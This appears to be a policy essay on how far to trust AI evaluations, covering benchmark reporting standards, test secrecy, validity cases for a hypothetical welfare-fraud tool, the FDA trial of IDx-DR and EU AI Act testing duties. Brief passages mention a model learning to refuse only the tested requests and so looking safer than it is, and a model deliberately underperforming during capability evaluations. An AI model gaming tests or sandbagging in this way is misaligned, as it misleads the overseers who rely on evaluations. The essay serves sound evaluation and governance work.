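| Construction and grading | The number and format of questions, who wrote the answers, who or what graded the responses, and how well graders agreed | The key may be wrong, or the format may allow guessing |
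| Elicitation | The exact version, the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and computing time | A low score may reflect a refusal or a poor prompt |
| Performance | Typical or best scores, uncertainty, number of runs, and results under other conditions | One score may be a lucky one |
| Baseline | How human experts or another comparison group did, and under what conditions | Readers need something to compare the score with |
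| Interpretation | The conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, forecasts, time allowed to study the results before release, and disagreements | The conclusion may not follow from the scores |

Most of this would also suit the fraud tool. The standard covers only reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues note that a report on badly flawed tests can still comply, as long as an outsider can see the flaws.

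Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion at least partly, and no report met any of the other seven. No report gave a sample question, full details of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would have overturned its conclusion.

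Small omissions could change what a reader concluded. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version with one right answer per question. The test's makers later recommended a harder version in which the model must find all the right answers, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, Gemini was ahead on three tests and roughly level on three more. (On the virology test the comparison flatters Gemini, since the experts had taken the harder version.)

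All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were grading companies against their own standard. They dealt with this fairly well by publishing their reasons and inviting the companies' safety teams to object. The reports date from spring 2025, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, so the counts are weak evidence about current reports.

### Keeping the questions secret

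If a developer publishes every test question, other experts can check them, but the questions could end up in a later model's training data. The harm depends on the test. A fraud tool that had seen the answers would look better than it is. A model that had memorized a biology test would look more dangerous than it is, which is the safer mistake. But if the test measured whether a model refuses dangerous requests, the model could learn to refuse those particular requests and look safer than it is. Published questions about weapons can also help an attacker directly.

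Held-back questions avoid both problems, but readers can't tell whether the questions are good. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons. Reed and colleagues could not tell from the description whether these required planning or only recalling facts. They recommend publishing one example, with details such as the name of the pathogen removed. Even if a later model memorized that example, its score would rise by at most 3 percentage points, and the developer could leave the question out of the score.

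When details are too sensitive to publish, STREAM accepts a statement from an independent party that has seen them. The statement can confirm, for instance, that the developer's elicitation followed good practice. It covers only what the independent party checked, but it is stronger than the developer's word alone, such as OpenAI's assurance to METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings on GPT-5. In a confidential review, the reviewer can also ask new questions and disagree with the conclusion, but the review takes longer and readers still have to trust the reviewer.

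Outside evaluators also need to protect their test questions from the developer. When they test a model on the company's servers, the company receives the questions and, if it keeps them, could train its next model on them. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not store evaluators' prompts or the models' answers, and OpenAI offered the same on request where technically feasible.

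The benefit agency would need a similar promise before running its withheld sample through the fraud tool, unless it ran the tool on its own computers. It can't publish the sample, because the files contain applicants' incomes and family details. It could publish an invented application, the definitions its investigators used and the full table of errors for each group. It could also let an outside expert read the real files under a confidentiality agreement that leaves the expert free to publish a critical conclusion.

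## Deciding how far to rely on a claim

Suppose an outside expert reads the agency's files and confirms the fraud tool's error rates. The agency then knows roughly how many frauds the tool will catch and how many honest applicants it will flag. It still has to decide whether to stop someone's rent payments because of a flag. That decision depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and on what the agency would do without the tool.

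### Seven questions

Mukundan and colleagues propose that an institution should write a *Validity Case* before it acts on an AI system's output. This is a reasoned account of the evidence for each claim that affects people, and in it the institution must answer seven questions. For the fraud tool, the answers might come from these sources.

| Question | What it means for the fraud tool | Who can answer |
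|---|---|---|
| What claim will support the decision? | A flagged application is likely enough to be fraudulent to justify holding back the rent | Agency |
| Do the observations support that meaning? | Investigators' verdicts separate fraud from honest mistakes | Company and agency |
| What could undermine the inference? | A short payroll history may mean that someone has just moved to the country | Company and agency |
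| Why does the evidence apply here? | The test cases resemble this year's applicants, forms and caseworkers | Agency |
| What reliance is justified? | A flag may stop a payment, or only prompt a phone call | Agency |
| Who must answer a challenge? | A named official can see the evidence, disregard the flag and release the rent | Agency |
| When must reliance change? | The company updates the tool, the rules change or many appeals succeed | Company and agency |

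In general, the provider supplies evidence of what the system can do and where it fails. The deployer has to justify using the system locally and defend the decision policy it actually uses. An assessor examines whether the evidence supports that use. The assessor should be independent if the consequences are severe, experts dispute the assumptions, or the institution has a reason to want a favorable answer. For the fraud tool, the agency has to answer most of the questions itself, even if the product it buys is well tested.

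Stanford HAI's shorter check of whether a test matches the claim covers roughly the first four rows. The other three rows are about what the institution may do with the answer. Mukundan and colleagues warn assessors not to average the answers into one score. Excellent test data would not make up for having nobody who can release a wrongly withheld payment.

The assessor can reach four findings, each with its own response.

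| Finding | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reformulate or withdraw it | The tool detects "dishonest people" |
| The claim is meaningful but the evidence is insufficient | Gather evidence, narrow the use or withhold reliance | Nobody has tested the tool on paper forms |
| The evidence supports a bounded use | Permit only that use, with enforceable limits and monitoring | Caseworkers check flagged online applications before stopping any payment |
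| The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails | Suspend reliance, find out how far the problem extends and reconsider past decisions | Many flags turn out to come from scanning errors |

The limits have to be communicated to the people and built into the software they are meant to restrain. If the agency approves the tool only as a prompt for caseworkers, but the payment system automatically suspends flagged applicants, the restriction has no effect.

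### Three claims in one hiring score

Mukundan and colleagues apply their method to a hypothetical employer that wants to reject applicants automatically if a model predicts that they will leave within a year. The model has predicted well for people hired under the old recruitment process. Managers describe a low score as a sign of poor diligence. The proposal therefore combines a prediction about who will stay, a judgment of character and a claim that rejecting low scorers will improve recruitment.

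Good predictions are direct evidence only for the forecast, and that evidence is incomplete. The employer has to decide whether someone it dismissed counts as having left, and how to treat records that end before the year is up. It also has no outcomes for applicants it rejected, who may differ from those it hired.

The judgment of character has the least support, because people also leave jobs to escape bad conditions or take better offers. The assessor should make the employer remove it wherever it appears, including from the reason codes attached to rejections and the guidance for managers.

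Even an accurate forecast of who will leave is not enough to support automatically rejecting low scorers. The employer also needs evidence that rejecting them helps. Suppose low scorers leave because managers give them the night shifts. If the employer rejects them, other people will work those shifts and may leave just as quickly. To find out whether rejection helps, the employer could run a supervised trial, investigate working conditions, and compare the model with a validated test of the job's tasks.

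An applicant with a low score might explain that a gap in their work history was a year spent caring for a parent. This may show that past employees are a poor comparison for this person, and the employer has to reconsider, even though no formula turns the explanation into a new probability. Any approval would also specify the kind of job, the applicants, the predicted outcome, the role of the score and the review procedure.

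### A rule for unsettled evidence

Evidence usually leaves a range of possible values. Mukundan and colleagues, who draw on the economist Charles Manski, would ask whether the proposed action is justified across the whole range. If it is, the evidence is enough for that decision. For example, if a bridge's limit is known only to be somewhere between 30 and 50 tonnes, a 10-tonne truck can cross without further tests, but a 40-tonne truck cannot.

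For the fraud tool, let B be the value of catching a fraud and C the harm of wrongly stopping an honest applicant's rent. Each year the tool catches 1,800 frauds and flags 4,900 honest applicants. If every flag stops a payment, using the tool pays only if

1,800B > 4,900C

so C must be below 0.37B. That limit changes with the error rates.

| Error rates | Frauds caught | Honest applicants stopped | Use pays if C is below |
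|---|---|---|---|
| As tested (sensitivity 90%, specificity 95%) | 1,800 | 4,900 | 0.37B |
| Specificity 93% | 1,800 | 6,860 | 0.26B |
| Sensitivity 70% | 1,400 | 4,900 | 0.29B |
| Both | 1,400 | 6,860 | 0.20B |

The tool is worth using in every row if the agency puts C at 0.1B, and in no row if it puts C at 0.5B, so in either case the agency can decide without narrowing the range. But at C = 0.3B, the tool gains 330B a year if its specificity is 95% and loses 258B if its specificity is 93%, so evidence that leaves both possibilities open is not enough to decide whether to use the tool.

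The random sample of 1,020 applications would not settle it either. At C = 0.3B, the agency breaks even at 6,000 wrongful stops, a false positive rate of 6.1%. The rate in the sample was 5%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 6.5%, which includes the break-even rate. If the tool also flagged 5% of a sample of about 1,800 honest applicants, the interval would end just below 6.1%. The agency would need more known frauds too, because at a 5% false positive rate the tool does net harm if it catches fewer than 1,470 of the 2,000 frauds.

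Before paying for more tests, the agency should look for an action that is justified whatever the results. With the cutoff raised to 90, the tool catches 1,200 frauds and flags 490 honest applicants, for a net gain of 1,053B at C = 0.3B. There would still be a net gain if it flagged eight times as many honest applicants as expected. A cutoff of 70 is better than 90 only if C is below 0.14B, because it catches 600 more frauds but stops rent for 4,410 more honest applicants. So 70 may be a poor setting even when using the tool at 70 is better than doing nothing.

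C, the average cost of a wrongful stop, may be more uncertain than either error rate. Suppose catching a fraud saves 6,000, a short delay costs a family 300, and an eviction costs 60,000. If one wrongful stop in 50 ends in eviction, C is about 1,500, or 0.25B. If one in 25 does, C is about 2,700, or 0.45B, and the tool does more harm than good even at the tested error rates. How often wrongful stops end in eviction depends on how fast caseworkers clear the flags, so testing the software alone can't measure it. Having a caseworker phone the applicant before stopping the payment might lower C for less money than the company would need to improve the model.

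### What the sum leaves out

At C = 0.3B, the tool's overall gain of 330B combines a gain of 499B from flagging citizens with a loss of 169B from flagging foreign nationals. The tool is wrong about foreign nationals so much more often that flagging them does more harm than good. The savings go to public funds, while the mistakes harm honest applicants. Some people would accept that if the savings were large enough, but they should at least see the figures for both groups.

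Rights also limit the decision. A large enough B would justify stopping almost anyone's rent, but applicants may be entitled to reasons and a hearing whatever the total. Mukundan and colleagues insist that strong validation does not remove such separate legal constraints. In the United States, courts deciding how much procedure the government owes someone follow *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits. They weigh the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision together with the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest. *Evaluation as Due Process* (2025), by Ho and three co-authors, argues that this test implicitly makes evaluation a legal duty. That seems persuasive, because an agency can say little about the risk of a wrong decision if it has never counted its errors.

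The sum also compares the tool with doing nothing, although the agency already has caseworkers who look for fraud. Suppose that without the tool they stop 3,000 payments a year, 1,000 of them fraudulent. At C = 0.3B, their work gains 400B, more than the tool's 330B. The tool is the better choice only if C is below about 0.28B.

Ho and colleagues favor such human baselines partly because they prevent people from holding AI to a standard, such as zero bias, that no existing procedure meets. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) ask whether the baseline should be the average human or the best one, and point out that the accuracy required depends on the job. An AI system that replaces dermatologists' yearly checks for skin cancer should be more accurate than the dermatologists, while one that helps a family doctor decide whom to refer could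 be less accurate.

Outperforming a bad procedure is also not much of an achievement for an AI tool. Ho and Martin call the choice between a dysfunctional status quo and reckless technological disruption a false one. CDT (2025), a technology policy group, wants public agencies to compare AI with other solutions before deciding whether to use it, and to keep revisiting the decision. The benefit agency might find that a clearer application form prevents more wrongful payments than the tool does, without accusing anyone.

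### The dispute over fixed thresholds

Wexler (2026), in *Metrics Not Thresholds*, advises regulators against setting a single minimum level of performance for AI tools in the US criminal legal system, even though it might spare each agency these calculations. Drawing on the law of evidence, she recommends that they instead require or encourage measures of reliability that decision-makers can understand.

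With the fraud tool, for example, a caseworker who knows that 27% of flags are right can treat a flag as a reason to phone the applicant. An agency that phones first can also make good use of a tool that would be unacceptable if its flags automatically stopped payments. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible conclusion from decision theory, that evaluations should measure the quality of forecasts across many cutoffs and base rates. Their review of papers at three major research venues found that most used a fixed cutoff or looked only at the top-ranked cases.

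Clear measures help only if people use them properly, though. British police inspectors found investigators who did not know that a facial recognition match was only a lead. The person the tool flags also has no say in whether to trust it. These are reasons to keep some tools away from decision-makers altogether. Duke Law's *Input Regarding AI and Criminal Justice* (2024) argues for conditions that include adequate and independent testing and a ban on black-box AI in criminal investigations.

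Levy and Perl (2026) argue in *Bounding the Black Box* that a public authority should set a numerical standard, specifying an acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs it applies to, and that engineers should then test whether a system meets it. Their model is aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. Their proposal usefully separates the value judgment from the measurement, so a company can't quietly relax the standard after seeing its results.

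Their measuring method is less convincing for a tool like the agency's. It makes many small random changes to an input and estimates how often a change would turn a correct classification into a wrong one. To cover a whole category, it repeats this for a random set of inputs that the system classified correctly. The calculation would leave out honest applicants whom the fraud tool flags from the start, so a tool with many false positives could still receive an excellent certificate. The method also excludes deliberate attacks, which matter when people try to defraud the agency.

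The comparison with aviation has limits as well. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below one in a billion per hour through testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. So aircraft makers rely heavily on analyzing the design and tracing each step of development, but nobody can yet examine a large neural network in the same way.

A pass mark set in advance can still be lenient. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of honesty. The developer's limit for answering restricted questions on biology and chemistry was 1 in 20. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, observe that AI companies also help to design and market evaluations that look neutral, so anyone relying on an evaluation should ask who chose the measure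 and the pass mark.

There are ways to set a limit in advance without using the same one everywhere. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a principle from European transport regulation under which a new system may add no more risk than the existing state of the art. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) proposes a formula for a system's robustness:

Required level = the higher of (public minimum) and (provider's claimed level − tolerated decline)

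If the agency applied this formula to specificity, with a claim of 95%, a tolerated decline of 1 point and a public minimum of 93%, the tool would need a specificity of at least 94%. The national sample's estimate of 95% would pass, but the lower end of its interval, about 93.5%, would not, so the agency would have to decide beforehand whether to use the estimate or the lower end. The formula also gives providers a reason to claim less, because a lower claim lowers the requirement until it reaches the public minimum, and for most uses of AI nobody has set such a minimum.

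Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds "cannot work" across uses as varied as those the EU regulates. Mukundan and colleagues also reject any universal accuracy threshold, but they want institutions to set the standard of evidence before testing, where feasible. The assessor would have to justify that standard based on the claim, the severity of the errors, who suffers them, whether they can be reversed, and the alternatives.

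This position seems right, because a threshold is the earlier calculation with someone's values of B and C filled in. For an agency that stops payments at C = 0.3B and trusts the tested sensitivity, the threshold is a false positive rate of 6.1%. At C = 0.1B, it would be about 18%. One number can't suit both agencies, but each can publish its own threshold before the test. A common minimum makes more sense where uses and harms are nearly the same everywhere, as in flight control, or where the people at risk can't rely on the institution to count their losses. Even then, decision-makers need the error rates Wexler wants them to have, since a tool that has passed can be wrong about most of the people it flags.

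### Evaluation as a continuing duty

A Validity Case is of little use to a buyer who has agreed not to test the product. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that nearly accepted a license forbidding any "test or review" of an AI product, even though its faculty included experts on AI governance. They argue that governments should evaluate AI systems for as long as they use them, and that US public law already provides most of the authority to do so.

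The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires federal agencies to set goals, measure results against a baseline and explain shortfalls. The Evidence Act of 2018 requires agencies to plan how they will study important programs. Procurement rules let agencies demand prototypes, inspect what they buy and make contractors keep evidence of quality. White House memos from 2024 and 2025 give agencies more concrete duties for AI, but each administration can rewrite the memos.

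Ho and colleagues propose evaluating AI systems more thoroughly when the stakes are higher. Every AI project would report performance measures. Systems that need closer monitoring would also have a quality plan, and the vendor would do much of the work. The most important systems would go through pilots or randomized trials, which can show whether a system caused an improvement.

A trial in Colorado shows why this last step can be worth the expense. The state's labor department tested a generative AI tool that helped staff gather facts for benefit claims. Reviewers liked the tool, and results were better than the historical baseline. The trial did not show the expected time savings, but it suggested that the tool might make different reviewers' work more consistent. If the department had relied on staff feedback, it would probably have bought the tool for the wrong reason. The British government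 also recommends randomized trials for new AI tools in the public sector, according to *New Guidance for Evaluating the Impact of AI Tools*, though it leaves accuracy and safety to separate checks.

### When the case becomes paperwork

The record of these US laws is also the best evidence against relying on them. Ho and colleagues report that the Department of Homeland Security published performance figures for a system that flags travelers and cargo as possible threats, including uptime, the value of drugs seized and the number of travelers denied boarding. The department exceeded every target, but none of the figures measured accuracy or false positives. In 2024 the department listed 26 AI uses that affected people's rights, but its evaluation plan for 2025 did not mention AI.

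Agencies also learned to choose goals they could reach. The Social Security Administration aimed to process disability claims in an average of 164 days in 2023 and took 218. It set its 2025 goal at 215 days. Evaluation is also short of money. The Treasury has more than 100,000 staff, but fewer than five work full-time on evaluation.

Ho and colleagues take the objection seriously but see the laws as a starting point whose value depends on what people add to them. They want specific outcomes and error costs, independent access to systems and data, enforceable rights to test, and consequences when a vendor refuses or a system fails. Many of the failures they describe come from the lack of these things. But the laws have gone years without them, so the reply offers a plan for reform but little evidence that it will work.

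The Validity Case faces the same danger and has less of a track record. Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that a completed template provides no assurance and that their proposal still needs testing. They would test whether assessors reach consistent, reasoned findings, whether affected people obtain remedies, and whether decisions are better than those made under existing oversight.

Until someone does that research, a relying party can check whether a particular case could change what anyone does. The fraud tool's case, for example, should state the false positive rate at which the agency will stop using the tool and name the official who has to switch it off.

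## What regulators ask of evaluations

The benefit agency in the example decides for itself how much evidence it needs before it uses the fraud tool. For many medical devices, a regulator decides this before anyone can buy the product.

### IDx-DR and its trial

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can blind people with diabetes. As Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues report in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018), it was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image. A clinic takes two photographs of each eye, and the software reports whether it found more than mild disease or that the photographs are too poor to judge.

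IDx, the company behind the software, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care clinics in 2017. They were 22 or older, with no symptoms of eye disease and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. A certified photographer then took a more extensive set with a different camera, and three expert readers graded those pictures without seeing the software's results. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside firm held the software and the results until the end, so the company could not adjust either.

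Of the 892 people who completed the trial, 819 had both a result from the software and a grade from the readers.

| | More than mild disease | Mild or none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

Sensitivity was therefore 87.4% and specificity 89.5%. Partway through the study, the researchers began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar to be sure of enough cases. Correcting for this gives a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

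The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, gives preset thresholds of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and the trial's estimates are above both. But the trial formally tested only whether sensitivity was above 75% and specificity above 77.5%. The researchers used the higher figures as the assumed performance when they calculated how many patients they needed. The 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial showed that sensitivity was above 75% but not that it was above 85%. The interval for specificity starts at 88.3%, which is above the higher threshold. If the true sensitivity is about 87.4%, ruling out anything below 85% would take roughly 750 people with the disease instead of 198, or about 3,000 participants in total.

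### Patients without a result

The software gave no result for 33 of the 852 people the readers had graded, because their photographs were too poor. (The FDA's summary gives 33 in one place and 38 in another.) Ten of the 33 had the disease, and the published sensitivity leaves them out.

If these patients count as missed cases, sensitivity falls to 173 of 208, or 83%. But the labeling tells clinics to retest them at once or refer them to an eye specialist. If they count as referrals, sensitivity rises to 88%, and specificity falls to 86% because 23 people without the disease are referred too. The right calculation depends on whether clinics follow the labeling.

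Another 40 people had no complete grade from the readers. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated the worst case, in which the software was wrong about all of them. Sensitivity would then be 80.7% and specificity 89.8%, which still passes the formal test. This is a good way to treat missing data because it shows how much the conclusion depends on the missing grades.

### What the trial added to a laboratory result

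An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower score in the clinics partly to the reference photographs, which covered more than twice as much of the retina as the images given to the software, and partly to the novice photographers. In the laboratory, the experts had graded the same images as the software, so disease outside the frame could not count as a miss.

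About 73% of the flags in the trial were correct, but the trial recruited additional high-risk patients. Among the 500 participants who weren't selected for high risk, 19% had the disease. At a clinic where 10% of patients have it, only about half of the flags would be correct. That is tolerable because a false flag leads to an eye examination, which people with diabetes should have every year anyway. The FDA gave this reasoning in its summary and noted that the disease progresses slowly, so a later screening may catch a case that the first one missed. The software flagged every participant with more advanced retinopathy.

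The alternative also mattered, because fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended, and earlier studies had found that ophthalmologists examining patients directly caught between 33% and 73% of cases by the same standard. The FDA inferred that earlier detection would help patients keep their sight, which the trial did not measure. That inference fails for any patient who never goes to the specialist.

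### An authorization as narrow as the trial

The FDA did not authorize an "accurate eye-disease detector". It permitted roughly the use that IDx had tested.

| In the trial | In the authorization or labeling |
|---|---|
| Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy | Only these patients |
| No symptoms such as blurred vision or floaters | Patients with stable vision and no visual symptoms |
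| Primary care clinics | Primary care clinics |
| One model of camera, the Topcon NW400 | Only that camera |
| Novice operators with four hours of training | The company must provide a training program |
| No measurement of accuracy on other eye diseases | A warning not to use the software to look for them |
| A locked version of the software | A protocol for deciding which changes need a new submission |

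The results support the warning about other diseases. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the software did not flag six of them. A patient who heard only "no disease detected" might have skipped the examination that would have found the enlarged cup.

The FDA also set rules for later devices of the same type. Their makers must report sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, each with a confidence interval, and test under the expected conditions of use. They must measure how much results vary with the operator and the camera. They must also justify treating several images from one patient as independent, because such images raise the same problem as the chatbot's 100 question variants.

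### When the product changes

The company has since changed both the software and the camera, and the evidence for each change was different. For a software version that the FDA cleared in June 2022, the company ran the new software on data from the original trial, according to Innolitics. Sensitivity was 87.7% and specificity 90.1%. Reusing old images costs little and allows a direct comparison, but each reuse gives a developer another chance to fit the software to those patients. The scores barely changed, so there is little sign of such fitting here.

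*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a study of a version of the system paired with a handheld camera, which takes one picture of each eye instead of two and covers less of the retina. Old images could not show how the system would perform with the new camera, so the researchers enrolled new patients at eight primary care practices in 2023, with FDA input on the study design.

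A company can also agree with the FDA on future changes in advance. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), covers what to put in such a plan for AI devices. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a change that fits the plan doesn't need the supplementary application normally required for changes to an approved device, provided the device remains safe and effective. The plan includes performance requirements for the changed device.

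This plan resembles the list of triggers for new tests that the benefit agency might agree on with the fraud tool's company. The test is set before anyone knows the result, which is a real protection. But the company then judges whether its own change passes, so the plan needs to be specific enough that a failure would be obvious to an inspector.

### The FDA's current advice on AI devices

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on what companies should submit for AI devices in general. Applying it would have revealed most of the weaknesses in the fraud tool's original test.

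The draft asks companies to keep test data away from the developers and generally to collect it from clinics that did not supply training data. One site is usually not enough to show that the data represent the intended patients. The FDA gives three or more geographically diverse US sites as an example of what may be appropriate. Companies should describe how the reference answers were determined, how uncertain they are and how much the clinicians who supplied them disagreed. They should also report results for subgroups.

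Another request concerns versions. A company should explain any difference between the version it tested and the version it will sell, so that the FDA can tell whether someone adjusted the model after seeing the test data. Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient* adds that the draft recommends a statistical analysis plan, with the subgroup analyses chosen in advance, and that companies should not clean their test data as they would training data. (Removing blurred photographs from IDx-DR's test would have hidden the 33 patients without a result.)

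None of this is binding, and the guidance is not final. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finishing it is among the FDA's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, along with drafting advice on generative AI. Generative AI's errors are harder to count than those of a device with three possible outputs.

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on generative AI medical devices and asked for comments on how to assess their risk, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the FDA's approach as rating a device on how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The Chamber, which represents device makers among other businesses, supports the idea but warns that a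 badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools.

Those two ratings concern how a device's errors lead to injuries. When a device acts independently, nobody is there to correct its errors, and when the consequences are serious, an uncorrected error does more harm. Neither rating measures how often the device is wrong, so a company would still have to measure that. The ratings can only help decide how good the measurement needs to be.

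### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act covers *high-risk* systems in many fields, including education, policing and public services. A tool that helps decide who receives housing benefit would probably count as high-risk. The main testing duties are in four articles, which the EU amended in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended versions.

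| Article | What the provider has to do | A good response for the fraud tool |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Test the system before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand | Set a maximum false positive rate of, say, 6% before running the test |
| 10 | Use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people and setting | Test on applications from the whole country, including scanned paper |
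| 13 | Tell deployers what accuracy to expect, what may change it and, when appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups | Report false positive rates of 4% for citizens and 9% for foreign nationals |
| 15 | Achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and declare the level and the metrics in the instructions | Declare both error rates at a cutoff of 70 |

The company would have had trouble satisfying Article 10 with its original test, because the test used one region's closed files. Article 10 also requires providers to consider the geographical, behavioral and functional setting where the system will be used, as far as its intended purpose requires. To calculate error rates by group, a provider may need sensitive data such as applicants' ethnicity. The Act allows this in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, under conditions that the amendment moved to a new Article 4a.

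A system's *intended purpose* matters because all four articles refer to it, directly or through the other requirements. The provider defines this purpose, and a narrow definition makes the duties easier to meet. But the purpose legally includes what the provider says in its promotional and sales materials as well as in its instructions. A company that advertises its tool to a national agency could not easily use the small print to limit it to online forms from one region.

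The qualifiers on these duties could matter just as much. Data must be free of errors only "to the best extent possible", and providers must tell deployers about performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". The provider's technical file for the authorities must cover accuracy for specific groups. So an inspector might see the 9% rate for foreign nationals while the agency using the tool does not, if the provider decides that telling the agency would be inappropriate.

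None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. An online edition of the EU AI Act's *Article 15* gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing safety laws cover, such as medical devices. For some of those products, the Commission can limit duties that the existing laws already cover. It has until August 2027 to specify which ones, so the maker of a system like IDx-DR can't yet be sure what the Act will add in Europe.

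### Who decides what accuracy is "appropriate"

As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain, most providers are allowed to assess their own compliance if they keep documents to support it. Some systems need an assessment by a government-approved outside organization. National authorities can check products already on the market and impose fines of up to €15 million.

"Accuracy" has a broader meaning in the Act than in statistics. When the European Commission requested technical standards, it defined accuracy as the system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, and said not to confuse this with statistical accuracy. So a provider that declares its system "95% accurate" has not necessarily described accuracy in the Act's sense, and an authority could ask why it chose that metric.

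Standards were meant to make such words more definite. European standards bodies write *harmonized standards* at the Commission's request, and the EU then lists them in its official journal. A company that follows one can presume that it meets the corresponding legal duty. The standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, was still being drafted in January 2026. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to cover how to select, measure and document metrics, but to leave the choice of acceptable error rates to providers and later to enforcement agencies. The Commission also has a separate duty to encourage benchmarks, but the researchers found no sign of what benchmarks, if any, would result.

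That seems a reasonable division of labor for a standard, because engineers on a committee have no special authority to decide how many honest applicants may lose their rent. But it means nobody outside the company makes that decision before the product goes on sale.

### Four choices inside one number

The April 2026 paper by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identifies choices a provider makes in any performance evaluation: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and what result is good enough. Each choice affects which errors count as acceptable, although it may look like a technical detail.

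The fraud tool shows how much the choice of metric matters. These are four common measures for the same software and the same applications, at the cutoffs discussed earlier.

| Measure | Cutoff 50 | Cutoff 70 | Cutoff 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 97% | 90% | 60% |
| Balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) | 91% | 92.5% | 79.8% |
| F1 score | 21% | 41% | 65% |
| Accuracy | 85.2% | 94.9% | 98.7% |

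A company that judged the tool by sensitivity would choose a threshold of 50, which would flag 14,700 honest applicants a year. One that used balanced accuracy would choose 70 and flag 4,900, and one that used accuracy or the F1 score would choose 90 and flag 490. The Act requires the provider to justify its metrics but does not prescribe any. A company could therefore set its threshold in advance, as Article 9 requires, and still choose the metric that makes its product look best.

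When a provider combines several measures into one, outsiders cannot easily see how it balanced them. The F1 score, for example, combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are right, using a formula (the harmonic mean) in which the weight of each is not obvious. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues favor reporting the measures separately. The provider still has to balance them by setting a threshold for each, but an inspector can see what it chose.

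Some measurement problems are easy to miss. A system will look better in testing than it will be with new patients if different photographs of the same patient appear in the training data and the test data. A test set can also have the right share of women, older people and each ethnic group but include almost no older women from one of those groups. Matching every combination takes a very large dataset, so the provider has to decide which combinations matter most.

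A threshold doesn't settle whether every group has to pass or how to treat uncertainty. If the limit on false positives is 6%, the fraud tool passes on its overall rate of 5% but fails on its 9% rate for foreign nationals. Article 15 requires the provider to declare a level of accuracy but doesn't mention a confidence interval. A declared sensitivity of 90% could come from catching 18 of 20 frauds or 1,800 of 2,000. The FDA's rules for retinal software are better here because they require a confidence interval for every measure.

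### The European code for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose to test it against, so the AI Act has separate rules for it. Providers of the most powerful models must evaluate them for *systemic risks*, meaning harms on a very large scale. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how providers can meet this duty. Signing the code is voluntary, and providers can try to show compliance in another way. The code's Safety and Security chapter lists four risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

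The chapter requires evaluations to have external validity, internal validity and reproducibility. An evaluation has external validity if its results hold outside the test, and internal validity if the evaluators made no mistakes in method and the result is correct for the test they ran. It is reproducible if someone who repeats it with the same data, code and conditions gets a consistent answer.

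When eliciting a model's capabilities, evaluators have to use methods at least as good as the state of the art and reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. If the danger is misuse, they must at least match what realistic misusers could get out of the model, and they must also match the tools and scaffolding they expect people to use with it. Barnett and Thiergart's condition for misuse is similar but stricter, since it requires evaluators to have an advantage over attackers. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, five of the eight companies fell short even of describing their elicitation methods.

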